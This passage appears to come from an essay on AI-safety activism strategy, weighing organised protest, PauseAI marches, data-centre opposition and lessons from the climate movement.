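Leicht also fears that organised protest would discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If funders had paid to organise it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. Violence by extremists could also discredit the cause. According to a federal affidavit, a man who had written about AI's risk to humanity threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive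 in 2026. The data-centre campaign has the same problem, since someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre.

Events since then partly support Leicht. Amnesty International, Black Lives Matter UK and the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, backed Pull the Plug's march in December, and the march made a vague demand for "people-led regulation". As he also predicted, opponents have called the protests fake. Eastman (2026) makes this charge in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* against demonstrations in San Francisco, in Poland and at an OpenAI office in Bellevue, near Seattle.

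But people make the same accusation against data-centre opponents, whose complaints are often plainly their own. A developer in Utah claimed that opponents had come in by bus. Some local groups do receive money from national funders such as the Climate Emergency Fund, which has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to organisations working on data centres and AI. Councils and voters have still sided with opponents. If critics will call almost any protest fake, a campaign that avoids protest gives up a lot for a little more credibility.

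PauseAI's march also suggests that one group can keep a narrow message while others broaden theirs. Its marchers carried placards about extinction, and as far as the rough estimates allow a comparison, there were at least as many of them as at the December march two weeks later. PauseAI's leaders da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement would make effective government regulation of AI more likely, and that hardly anyone is building one. Quiet persuasion, the alternative, has proved fragile. President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act.

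Leicht instead proposes supporting separate groups with narrower concerns, such as organisations of young people, workers or artists. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups are easier to keep to one purpose, and nobody could mistake them for a front for AI safety. But like data-centre opponents, they may get what they want without addressing the largest risk.

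### Lessons from the climate movement

Writers who compare AI with climate change disagree about what climate campaigners got wrong. According to climatexai, campaigners treated 1.5°C of warming as the point beyond which catastrophe was certain, and then had to explain why there was still hope when 2024 became the first full year above it. People who argue about the exact date when AI will reach human level may be making the same mistake. Climate campaigners also long saw adapting to a warmer world as a kind of surrender, gave up on China too early, relied on facts and fear, and expected a crisis to bring about the change they wanted.

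climatexai argues that safety campaigners lead with the wrong subject, citing an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI systems going rogue. The essay concludes that personal arguments were "the way in all along" for the climate. The experiments on climate messages give little support to that claim, since making the danger feel closer hardly changed what people did.

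The neuroscientist Erik Hoel drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2023. He wrote that AI safety advocates should copy what worked for climate activists: "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, draws two other lessons from the same history. He thinks campaigners should not trust the industry and must keep AI from dividing the parties as climate change has. Each of these readings is plausible, but we cannot tell from the history of one movement which of its choices affected the outcome.

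The comparison also has limits that climatexai acknowledges. AI companies promise benefits as large as a cure for cancer, which fossil fuel companies never did, and this makes it harder to argue for restraint. But a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people cause emissions, so AI campaigners have a clearer opponent than climate campaigners had. However, no single body could end the matter in one evening, as New Brunswick's council could, because stopping every one of those companies would take an agreement between several governments.
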